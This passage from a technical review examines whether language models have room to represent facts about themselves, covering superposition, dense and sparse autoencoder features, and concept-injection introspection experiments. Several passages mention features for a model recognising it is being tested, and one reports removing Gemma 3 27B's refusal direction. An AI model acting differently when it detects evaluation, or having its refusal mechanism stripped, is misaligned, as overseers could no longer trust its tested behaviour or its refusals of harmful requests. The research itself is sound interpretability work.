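In a self-model, one misread fact can therefore corrupt every conclusion that depends on it. If a network misreads "I am unsure", it may also be wrong about pairs such as "I am unsure and giving medical advice" or "I am unsure and contradicting a source". But a network does not need to get every possible pair right. Most of those trillions of trillions of outputs would be meaningless, and errors in outputs that no later layer uses do no harm.

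### Estimates from trained models

These limits concern what a network of a given width could do, but how many features real models use is much less certain. Adler and Shavit cite a count of about twelve million interpretable features in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, though Anthropic's researchers thought the true number was probably orders of magnitude higher. The twelve million figure came from sparse autoencoders, so it depends on how many features the autoencoders could represent.

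*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) instead estimates how many directions a model has room for. Guha assumes that a model tolerates about as much overlap between features as between the vectors for unrelated tokens, and sets the tolerance two standard deviations above the average overlap between those vectors. For Llama 2 7B, which has a width of 4,096, the tolerance is 0.0645. Guha then optimises sets of up to 32,000 vectors to be as far apart as possible and fits a formula to the results. The formula gives Llama 2 7B room for about 40 million directions, of which its vocabulary needs about 64,000.

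The 40 million figure is an extrapolation to sets more than a thousand times larger than any Guha tested. It also depends heavily on the choice of formula, and a simpler version that fits the same data nearly as well would give about 2 billion. Guha also points out that the figure describes what is geometrically possible, and that the model may use far less.

Guha infers that training packs directions more tightly than chance, but the comparison behind this is doubtful. The packing formula limits the *largest* overlap in a set, while the tolerance of 0.0645 is a typical upper value that some pairs exceed. Random vectors of this width, measured in the same way as the tokens, would have an overlap of about 0.03, which is less than that of the trained vectors.

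Direct measurements also suggest that trained features are packed somewhat worse than random ones. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, studied 40 sets of directions from trained models, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the output weights of feed-forward layers. For each set they calculated the average squared interference under the best possible linear readouts:

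| Set of directions | Interference above the theoretical minimum |
|---|---|
| Random directions | 0 to 0.05% |
| Sparse autoencoders trained on a model with random weights | 0.4 to 0.65% |
| The 40 sets from trained models | 0.55 to 20% |

The middle row shows that fitting an autoencoder causes little of the excess, so most of it must come from what the models learned. Some features' directions stand well apart from the rest, while others are crowded together. If the running example had the worst excess, 20%, its limit would fall modestly, from about 37 readable features to about 31. Crowding related features together may help the model in other ways.

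Borobia and colleagues also found that the training objective can matter more than the width. They trained 400 small networks to store sparse features. With the usual squared error, linear readouts were guaranteed to work only when no more than one feature was active. With an error measure that penalizes large mistakes more heavily, they were guaranteed to work for up to about ten active features at a width of 400. Language models are trained on neither objective, so it is unclear which case they resemble.

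Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a way to measure how much superposition a network uses. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate *p*, each feature's share of the total activation over many inputs. The effective number of features is:

effective features = exp(−sum over features of *p* × ln *p*)

A thousand features with equal shares count as a thousand, while two with shares of 90% and 10% count as only 1.4. Dividing this effective count by the number of neurons gives the effective features per neuron, and a value above 1 indicates superposition.

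The measure closely tracked the true amount of superposition in toy models. It detected none in small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, whose inputs are not sparse. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, superposition was highest in the early feed-forward layers and then declined. Bereska and colleagues also trained image classifiers to resist deliberately misleading inputs. After this training, networks with plenty of capacity for their task used more features, and those with little capacity used fewer.

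This last result suggests that at least some trained networks have unused capacity, which they use when training favors it. But a typical self-fact would barely affect the measure. A feature active on one token in a thousand contributes so little to the total activation that thousands of such features could be present without changing the result much.

### Whether single neurons are already clean

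Some researchers now question how much superposition trained networks use. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its best-known examples of superposition. One is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken this as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata argues that the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

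The share of neurons in InceptionV1's last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100% after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata also looked at language models and estimates that about 90% of their neurons have one main function if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

A month later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, produced similar evidence by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds the name "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

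The news report also quotes sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University described Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, though the experiments by Shone and Dunlap give part of it firmer support.

Even if every neuron responded to only one feature, the residual stream could still contain heavy superposition, and may need it. Far more neurons write to the stream than it has dimensions, and each writes along its own direction. If most of them serve different functions, those directions cannot all be at right angles to each other.

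Each neuron also applies its own activation function, which encourages features to align with individual neurons. The residual stream only sums what the layers write to it, so features there can point in any direction. Since a self-model has to pass through the stream to reach later layers, evidence about neurons cannot show that it is carried without interference from other features.

The number of neurons a model needs at once may be more informative. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse. A forum post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), reports that Tigges and colleagues' figures come from a single model, whose prediction error rose by only 2.9% when it kept 320 of 4,096 neurons on each token. inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the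 same rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

In a single layer with the usual four neurons per dimension of the stream, 21.5% of neurons being active would mean almost one active neuron per dimension. That is far more than the few dozen features that linear readouts can separate. However, several neurons can add to the same feature, and later layers may not need to tell all their contributions apart.

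### Whether models have room left for self-features

A network probably has enough room to store self-features. The 10,000 self-facts in the running example would use 0.025% of Guha's estimated 40 million directions, or 2.5% if the true capacity were a hundred times smaller. Whether it has enough room to compute with them depends on how many combinations it needs. By the counting argument, 10,000 combinations of self-facts with task features would use about 2% of the information in a layer of 4,096 neurons, at one bit per weight. Combining each of 500 self-facts with 1,000 topics would use nearly all of it, although a network could spread the work over many layers.

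Nobody has shown that language models already use all of this capacity, or that they leave it unused. But even a full network could add self-features by replacing others. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues dropped their least important features when they could not store everything, and a language model could do the same if a fact about itself improved its predictions more than the feature it replaced. The number of features a layer can combine at once is a tighter limit. If ordinary text already activates more than about 20 features that a layer must combine, adding even a few active self-features would make the layer's other results less reliable.

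## Whether the states a self-model must track are sparse or dense

Superposition saves room only for features that are usually zero, and it did not appear in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues when every feature was always active. A fact such as "this answer contradicts my previous one" is probably false most of the time, and so sparse, but a network has some level of confidence at every token.

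Most of the evidence on how often features are active comes from sparse autoencoders. Their training favours rarely active features, yet some are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Researchers disagreed about whether these dense features reflected something real in the models or a flaw in the method.

### Dense features in Gemma 2 2B

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model with 26 layers and a width of 2,304. They counted a feature as dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens. The test had three steps:

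1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the output of the model's last layer and find the directions of its dense features.
2. Remove the part of the space that those directions span from every activation.
3. Train a new autoencoder on what remains.

When Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense features and trained a new autoencoder, it produced almost no dense features. If the training method had created them, the new autoencoder should have produced a fresh set. Dense features still appeared when the directions of an equal number of sparse features were removed instead. The result was the same for autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 features. Longer training did not eliminate dense features, whose number settled early and then stayed level.

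This is good evidence that part of the model's state is active much of the time, but it does not show that each dense feature corresponds to one thing the model tracks. Sun and colleagues note that an autoencoder can mix dense quantities that are usually active at the same time, and they suspect that some dense features are noisy sums of many sparse ones.

Most of the densest features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An autoencoder's features cannot be negative, so it uses two features to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative. Each pair therefore takes up only one dimension of the model's state.

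This lets us estimate how many dimensions the dense features need. Sun and colleagues report that 21 features make up 20% of the dense ones at the last layer, which implies about 105 in total. These would span about 53 dimensions (2.3% of the width) if they all formed pairs, and at most 105 (4.6%) if none did. The last two layers have more dense features than earlier layers, so the share is probably lower in the middle of the model.

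Sun and colleagues sorted the dense features by what they track:

| What the features track | Where they appear |
|---|---|
| Position in the sentence or paragraph | Mostly before layer 10 |
| Position in the whole text | Throughout the model |
| Whether a word carries meaning (such as a noun or verb) or is grammatical | Early layers |
| The current topic | Middle layers |
| The first letter of the next token | Last layer |
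| Signals with little direct effect on the next token, including output uncertainty | Last layers |

One further pair follows the direction along which the model's activations vary most. Together these classes cover less than half of the dense features.

### Dense signals about the model's own processing

The clearest example of a dense signal about the model itself is a pair of features that tracks and regulates how uncertain its output is. In its final step, the model turns its state into a score for every possible next token, and some directions in the state hardly affect these scores. Only 0.4% of the features at the last layer lie substantially along the ten directions with the least effect, but they include 40% of the dense features.

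A direction that barely affects the token scores can still be useful, because the model rescales its state to a standard size before the final step. Suppose the part of the state that affects the scores has length 3 and the rest has length 4. The whole state then has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the first part to 0.6. Without the rest, that part would have length 1 after rescaling. The model can therefore bring the scores closer together by writing a large value along such a direction, which makes its prediction less certain without changing the top-scoring token.

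The combined activation of one opposed pair of features closely followed the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. When Sun and colleagues replaced the state's value along the pair's line with a constant, entropy fell. The effect was much smaller when they also kept the rescaling factor fixed, so the signal affects entropy largely through the rescaling. Some other features in the same group had little effect on entropy, and it is unclear what they do.

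This pair is a self-representation, but it tracks uncertainty partly by causing it, which makes it more of a control than a record. Because it is in the last layer, only the output step can use it, and no layer can combine it with another fact, such as that the question is medical. The confidence signal in Gemma 3 27B forms in the middle layers and moves between token positions, so it is closer to what a self-model would need. The probes that found this signal return a value at any token, so they do not show how often it is active.

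Position is a weaker case, because it describes the text as much as the model. It is also a measure of how far the model has got, which is relevant to almost every prediction. When Sun and colleagues inserted extra line breaks, the features that track paragraphs did not change, so these features seem to follow the real structure of the text.

The topic features are more unusual because their meaning changes between texts. In one text, a feature was active on facts about a casino and its opposite on the search for a buyer. In another, the same two features separated healthcare from a press conference.

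To test whether these features affect what the model writes, Sun and colleagues pushed its state towards one member of a pair and had it continue the text. A second language model judged which member's passages the continuation resembled more. For one pair, 81.5% of the resulting changes went in the intended direction. Across the eleven pairs with the strongest effects, the judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when it compared continuations with passages from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when the passages came from other texts.

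Sun and colleagues suggest that these directions act like registers, which store whichever idea is current, though they cannot rule out that each direction has a single abstract meaning that is hard to describe. If they are right about registers, a network could also use one dense direction for different facts about itself at different times. Later layers would need other information to identify which fact the direction currently held.

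Most of the densest features seem to be about the text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes the ten densest of 30 million features in a Claude Haiku model. The researchers could interpret six, and many concerned grammar or the way text divides into tokens, such as commas, line breaks and places where a sentence could end. They were surprised that these features had not split into sparser ones in such a large set. Their method describes what the layers compute, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes what the state contains. This difference may be why they found no opposed pairs.

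### Sparse features about the model itself

Some facts about a model itself are sparse, including whether it recognises a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active on only one group across all four categories, and found the best ones in the middle layers. One feature was active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the invented names "Wilson Brown" and "Turquoise Submarine".

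These features affect what the model does. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. When Ferrando and colleagues changed the weights so that no component could write along the "unknown" direction, the model refused much less often. The "unknown" feature works partly by reducing later heads' attention to the name, through which they normally retrieve facts about it.

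Ferrando and colleagues excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. Their results show that sparse self-facts exist and influence behaviour, but not that self-facts are usually sparse.

They also found a feature in an earlier Gemma model that helped predict wrong answers, with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. This feature was also active on news reports that the cause of a fire was under investigation or that someone's condition was undisclosed. It may represent missing information in general. If so, this feature alone would not allow a later layer to distinguish information missing from the model from information missing from the text.

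Features that represent being tested may also be sparse. The forum post *selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in gemma 3* describes sparse autoencoder features of this kind in Gemma 3 27B. The probe that Heidari and colleagues used cannot show whether such features are sparse, because it gives every prompt a score.

If 1% of conversations are tests, a feature for being tested might be active on only 1% of tokens overall, but on every token during a test. Throughout that conversation, it would count toward the few dozen features that can be active at once. So would features for other facts that last a whole conversation, such as having agreed to keep something secret. Interference depends on how many of these facts hold at the same time, so a low average frequency can be misleading.

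A model's persona, the character it takes on in a conversation, looks more like a small set of dense quantities. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and averaged their activations over the responses for each role. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. The main direction runs from roles such as consultant and reviewer to roles such as ghost and bard. Models can drift along it during a conversation, especially when users are emotionally vulnerable or ask the model to reflect on its own processes.

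Lu and colleagues do not report how often a persona feature is active, but every response has some position on this scale. On ordinary chat responses, the persona directions accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in the models' activations. Some of that variation may not be about persona, since the same directions could also encode tone or subject matter.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

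Sparse autoencoders do not reconstruct activations perfectly, and a self-model might need to track something in the part they miss. The usual scores make this part look very small. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, explain that language models produce extremely large values at a few positions, which influence where attention goes. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. An autoencoder can score well by reconstructing that direction, even if it does badly on everything else. The correction is simple:

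share missed outside the main direction ≈ reported share missed ÷ (1 − main direction's share of the variance)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, an autoencoder that explained 99.96% of the total variance missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. Across the models, autoencoders with 64 active features missed between 12% and 33% of that variance. Handling the main direction separately reduced the error by about a third for Qwen-2.5-7B, which would leave about 22%, but by less than 5% for the other models. These autoencoders had only four times as many features as the models had dimensions, and larger ones might miss less.

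Delisle and Tan also show that a single dense dimension can appear as dozens of features, so the number of dense features is a poor guide to the number of dense dimensions. Their autoencoders used between 38 and 106 features to reconstruct the main direction, and these features differed from one training run to the next. At positions with extremely large values, about 63 of the 64 active features in three of the models pointed partly along that direction.

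Some of what the autoencoders miss is probably sparse features they have not yet learned. Peng and colleagues prove that, if activations really are sums of sparse features, larger autoencoders will recover the most common features first, then rarer ones. A fact about the model that was true on one token in a million would be among the last to appear. This would support the view that a fixed-width network can represent itself richly, because such rare facts are easy to store in superposition.

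The part of the activations that sparse autoencoders miss could also contain dense quantities. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict autoencoders' errors linearly from the original activations of three open models. The predictions explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the errors, which suggests that the autoencoders were mostly failing to learn whole regions of the activation space. A region that encodes a dense fact about the model itself could be among them, though the study did not identify one.

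In the middle layers, the errors that a linear prediction could not explain stayed about the same size as the autoencoders grew, provided the number of active features was fixed. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on these errors, the features were harder to interpret than those from the predictable part, so the unexplained errors probably contain fewer undiscovered features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024) had also found signs of an error that larger autoencoders would not remove. They suggested that it could be unstructured noise or structure that a sum of sparse features does not capture.

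Some of what autoencoders miss affects the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power. Engels and colleagues found that both kinds of error made predictions worse in proportion to their size. A self-model built only from the features researchers have found would therefore leave out some causes of the model's behaviour.

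### How much room dense quantities need

Suppose a network must track *r* quantities that vary independently and by the same amount at every token. Sparsity cannot help, because none of the quantities is usually zero. If they share *D* dimensions, and *D* is no larger than *r*, the best linear readouts recover on average:

share of each quantity's variance recovered = *D* / *r*

Every readout of 100 dense quantities can be perfect in 100 dimensions, but in 50 dimensions the readouts lose half the variance on average, however the network arranges the directions. A dense quantity therefore needs a dimension nearly to itself. But quantities that vary together can share dimensions, and a bias can subtract quantities that never change.

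The running example has a limit of about 37 active features in 4,096 dimensions, so each active feature in superposition uses the capacity of about 110 dimensions. By this rule, a feature active on more than about one token in 110 would take up less room in a dimension of its own. The exact threshold depends on how many errors the network can tolerate, but dense features, which are active on more than one token in ten, are far above it.

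Gemma 2 2B may store its dense features in this way. Removing a small part of its activation space eliminated nearly all of them, and the densest ones occupy largely the same part from layer 10 to layer 22.

If the network reserves one dimension for each dense quantity and keeps its other features out of those dimensions, the cost at a width of 4,096 is:

| Independent dense quantities | Share of the width | Sparse active features still readable |
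|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 37 |
| 100 | 2.4% | 36 |
| 500 | 12% | 33 |
| 1,000 | 24% | 28 |
| 2,000 | 49% | 19 |
| 4,096 | 100% | 0 |

Tracking a hundred dense quantities would leave the network with one fewer readable sparse feature. A self-model of 500 facts that are all active at every token would have far too many to read from superposition, but it would fit in 12% of the width. Density is therefore a much smaller obstacle than it first appears, as long as the network tracks a fixed set of quantities. Tracking an entire fully dense state would take every dimension and leave none for the task.

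The answer depends on how many independent dense quantities a self-model needs, and the evidence on that is limited:

| What the model tracks | Independent quantities found | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Output uncertainty | 1 | Sun and colleagues |
| Position in the sentence, paragraph and text | About 3 | Sun and colleagues |
| Current topic | Up to 3 in one layer, among the pairs with the strongest effects | Sun and colleagues |
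| Persona | 4 to 19, for 70% of the variation between roles | Lu and colleagues |

These add up to at most 26 directions, or 0.6% of a width of 4,096. The total is only a rough guide, because it combines results from different models and includes only what researchers looked for. A finer description of the persona would need more directions.

The dense features in Gemma 2 2B suggest a higher limit. Its last layer has roughly 105 of them, many of which are clearly about the text. Even if all of them concerned the model itself, they would take up less than 5% of its width. But that limit does not cover the part of the state that autoencoders fail to reconstruct. Nobody knows how many independent quantities that part contains or how many of them a self-model would need. A hundred more would take up little of a 4,096-dimensional state, but 2,000 more would take up about half.

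## What language models can report about their own activations

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers reading models' activations. A model's own reports are a harder test, because later layers have to read a fact and turn it into words. If superposition provides enough capacity, a model that has learned to report facts about its state should be able to report many of them. If width is the limit, reports should become less accurate as the number of facts grows, and wider networks should be more accurate. A model that relies on a compressed self-model should be accurate about a few things and vague or wrong about the rest.

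### Predicting labels taken from the model's own activations

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, borrowed an idea from neurofeedback, in which people watch a live reading of their own brain activity and learn to change it. They tested whether a model could learn to predict a score computed from its activations:

1. Run the model on a sentence and average its residual stream over the tokens, at one layer.
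2. Measure how far the average lies along a chosen direction.
3. Label the sentence 1 if the result is above the median and 0 if it is below.
4. Show the model a series of labelled sentences and ask it to label a new one.

The sentences described moral and immoral behaviour in the first person. One direction came from a classifier trained to tell the two apart. The others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, ranked from most variation to least.

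Llama 3.1 8B got better at reporting its activations as it saw more examples. It learned the moral direction fastest and predicted it best. It did worse on the principal components, especially the later ones. An "ideal observer", a linear classifier with full access to the activations, was much more accurate than the model. Li and colleagues infer that the directions a model can report span a space with far fewer dimensions than the residual stream.

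The ideal observer's results suggest that width was not what limited self-representation here. The observer used the same activations as the model's own layers, and a weighted sum was enough to read the information from them. The model may have been unable to use that information, or it may not have identified which direction the labels followed. The second problem is hard for any learner, because a direction in 4,096 dimensions has 4,096 coordinates and a few hundred labelled sentences cannot determine them all. Directions that separate the sentences in an obvious way are much easier to infer. The small reportable space could therefore partly reflect how much a model can learn from a limited number of examples.

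Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether the task requires any access to activations. They trained a classifier on the input embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them. It predicted the labels derived from the first principal component at least as well as the model did with the same number of examples. They also created an arbitrary direction by training the classifier that defines it on shuffled moral labels. The model's accuracy on this direction fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

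Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, which asked models how strongly their stored knowledge held up against a false statement in the prompt. The models chose among three levels the researchers had calculated from the activations. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Classifiers given only the embeddings of two names from the question scored 50% and 57%.

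These controls show that the models could have done as well without using their own activations, but not that the models ignored them. The failure on the arbitrary direction is also ambiguous, because such a direction is hard to learn from examples even with perfect access to the activations.

### Noticing an injected concept

Concept injection avoids this problem by adding a concept to the activations that is absent from the text. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced it in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey found a direction for each of 50 words by recording a model's activations when a user asked about that word and subtracting the average for other words. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey added a word's direction to the residual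 stream from just before the question until the end of the answer.

To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, claim detection and name the right concept. The claim had to come before any mention of the concept, because otherwise a model pushed towards the word "bread" could write it and then infer from its own text that something had happened.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. It usually missed weak injections, while very strong ones took over its answers. After a strong injection of "dust", for example, it described a speck of dust as if it could see one. When the prompt did not mention injections and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

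A success rate of 20% is low given the available capacity, since naming one word takes only about 17 of the roughly 800 bits in the running example's sparse state. An injected concept also adds only one active feature, usually a strong one.

In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues ran a stricter version of the experiment on an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected one of nine concepts while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking the model about it. To answer correctly, the model had to retrieve a trace of the concept from earlier token positions.

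When the prompt gave only a plain description of the experiment, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, an injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The same document reduced the accuracy of a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, from 75% to 38%, where chance is 50%. A prompt cannot change a network's width, so results that vary this much with the wording are poor evidence of a width limit.

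Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a numbered list, which they shuffled between trials. In the best of 24 prompt conditions, its choice carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept, roughly equivalent to narrowing nine options to three. The model almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". Its choice carried 0.61 bits with the plain description and 1.05 bits with the document.

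The 1.66 bits came from applying the model's final step early, to the state at layer 62 of 64. The signal weakened in the last two or three layers, and the model's actual answers contained less information. The maximum of 3.17 bits comes from having nine options, so the result does not measure how much the residual stream could hold.

The model's answers revealed the most about which concept was present on prompts where it did no better than chance at detecting an injection. A concept can evidently persist and influence a choice without the model recognising it as injected.

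### How one model decides between yes and no

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced detection through Gemma 3 27B, mostly with injections at layer 37 of 62. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but describe what a feed-forward block computes. The process they found has three steps:

1. Features in the layers just after the injection respond to it. Each is sensitive to certain directions and becomes more active as the injection gets stronger.
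2. Together, these features suppress others in later layers that push the model to answer "No".
3. If the suppression is strong enough, the model answers "Yes".

Macar and colleagues call the early features evidence carriers and the later ones gates. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers. Some relate to the injected concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others normally respond to interjections or changes of direction in informal text. The gates are most active when no concept has been injected, so the model outputs "No" by default.

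Resetting the 200 most important gates to the values they would have had without an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from trials with an injection into trials without one made the model claim to detect one up to 25% of the time. No small group of carriers was essential, but removing all the carriers that feed the main gate roughly doubled that gate's activity.

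The model has far more evidence carriers than dimensions, as superposition allows, although the exact number depends on the size of the transcoders. All this evidence feeds into a single decision about whether something is unusual, which is about the simplest fact a model could represent about itself. Adding up many weak signals also cancels much of the interference. Reporting on each carrier separately would be much harder, and nothing in the study suggests that the model can do it.

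### What a "yes" can show

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Strong injections at the first layer raised the score for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 on the question about injection, and by 3.22 on unrelated questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. This bias could explain the model's apparent 97% accuracy at detecting those injections.

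This explanation does not fit every model. Lindsey ran a similar control on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers. In Gemma 3 27B, Macar and colleagues found pairs of opposite directions that both triggered detection, which would not happen if detection depended only on how far the model's state had moved in one "yes" direction.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used stricter controls on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They asked control questions that resembled the injection question but whose correct answer was always "no". At one setting, Qwen said in 29% of its answers that it felt as though it had hands. At many layers, it was also as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Detection was clearly higher than on all the controls only at some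 layers.

Lederman and Mahowald also found that the models often detected an injection without identifying the concept. Qwen detected up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, but never named more than 13.9% correctly. Of the specific wrong concepts it named, 75% were "apple". Both models tended to guess common, concrete words when they were wrong, whereas partial access to the concept should have led to related guesses. Even the correct answers may not show access to the concept, since the injection continued while the model was writing and made the injected word more likely.

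Detection itself may not be specific to injections. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but they left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed the ordinary test, often reported these trials as injections. The researchers then offered a third answer for manipulated text. Llama performed close to chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

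If a model uses the fact that its state is unusual to answer a question, it has a self-representation in the sense defined earlier. Singh and colleagues use a stricter standard. They point out that a simple rule could report tampering whenever the activations were unusually large, without representing anything about them as the model's own state. By either standard, a model that can report only that its state is unusual is far from having a rich self-model.

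Another experiment by Hahami and colleagues provides the clearest evidence of something more specific. They showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked which. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and a general shift towards answering "yes" could not have helped. If its errors were spread evenly over the other sentences, its answers carried up to about 2.4 bits of information about which sentence received the injection. It also identified the stronger of two injections with up to 83% accuracy. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after roughly the first third of the layers.

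The best layer for an injection varies widely between models and tasks:

| Model | Task | Best layer for the injection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Find the injected sentence | 2 of 32 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Detect and name the concept | 37 of 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Detect and name the concept | About two-thirds of the way through |
| Qwen3-235B | Detect an injection | 30, in tests from 20 to 90 |
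| Qwen3-235B | Name the concept | 70, in tests from 20 to 90 |

The residual stream has the same width at every layer, so width alone cannot explain why a model reports an injection at one layer but not at another. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the model needs enough layers after the injection to gather the signal before it fades. Models may be better at naming a concept when it is injected late, because the injected direction passes through fewer layers before it affects the next word. A poor score can therefore result from injecting at the wrong depth for the task.

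### Whether training or room explains the poor reports

If models report little because they lack room, changing their training without widening them should not help much. Several experiments allow this comparison.

Macar and colleagues tested versions of the open model OLMo-3.1-32B that its developers published at each stage of training, all with the same width. After initial training on text, and again after training on example answers, the model could not distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. It could do so after direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Its rate of false claims fell almost to zero, and its detection rate rose to about 10 percentage points above that.

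This ability seems to depend on the contrast between better and worse answers. Training only on the better answers did not produce it, and neither did randomly swapping which answer in each pair counted as better. No particular subject matter was necessary. Models seem to acquire the ability as a side effect of learning to prefer some answers to others. However, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, still describe the general effect of such training on self-monitoring as unclear.

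The same training may also teach models to deny having internal states. Macar and colleagues removed the direction that Gemma 3 27B uses to refuse requests. Although this left the model with one fewer direction to work with, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model detected and correctly named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%.

Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector and added it to the output of one layer on every input. It raised detection by 75% on concepts not used in training, with no false positives. They appear to mean percentage points, since they write the 53-point gain the same way. The proportion of trials in which the model both detected and named the concept rose by 55%. They think the vector mainly makes the model more willing to report what it already detects.

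In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to detect injected concepts, training them on 500 concepts and testing them on 121 others. Qwen 2.5 32B's detection rate rose from 7.9% to 95.5%, and it named the right concept in 71.2% of cases. None of the models reported an injection when there was none.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) compares what models' activations contain with what the models report. Ferrara altered the activations of eight open models, without injecting meaningful concepts, and asked the models whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of trials on two of the models, their answers scored 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Linear probes on the same two models detected the change with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy at the layer where it was made. The probes made no errors on the test data in the later layers Ferrara checked,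 so the information was still available shortly before the models answered. One of the two, Qwen 2.5 7B, always said that nothing had changed, but with lower confidence when something had. After fine-tuning, a version of this model correctly identified all 100 altered trials and all 100 unaltered ones, even though the alterations used directions that had not appeared in its training.

None of these changes made the network wider:

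| Change | Model | Detection before | Detection after | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an explanatory document (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.3% | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Removing the refusal direction (Macar and colleagues) | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Fine-tuning on injected concepts (Fonseca Rivera and Africa) | Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 0% |
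| Fine-tuning on altered activations (Ferrara) | Qwen 2.5 7B | About 0% | 100% | 0% |

The gains are too large for a lack of room to be the main reason models fail to report a single injection. Width also does not predict which models learn best. Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B both have a width of 3,584, and after Fonseca Rivera and Africa's training they detected 85.5% and 90.8% of injections. Llama 3 8B is wider, at 4,096, but detected only 43.3%.

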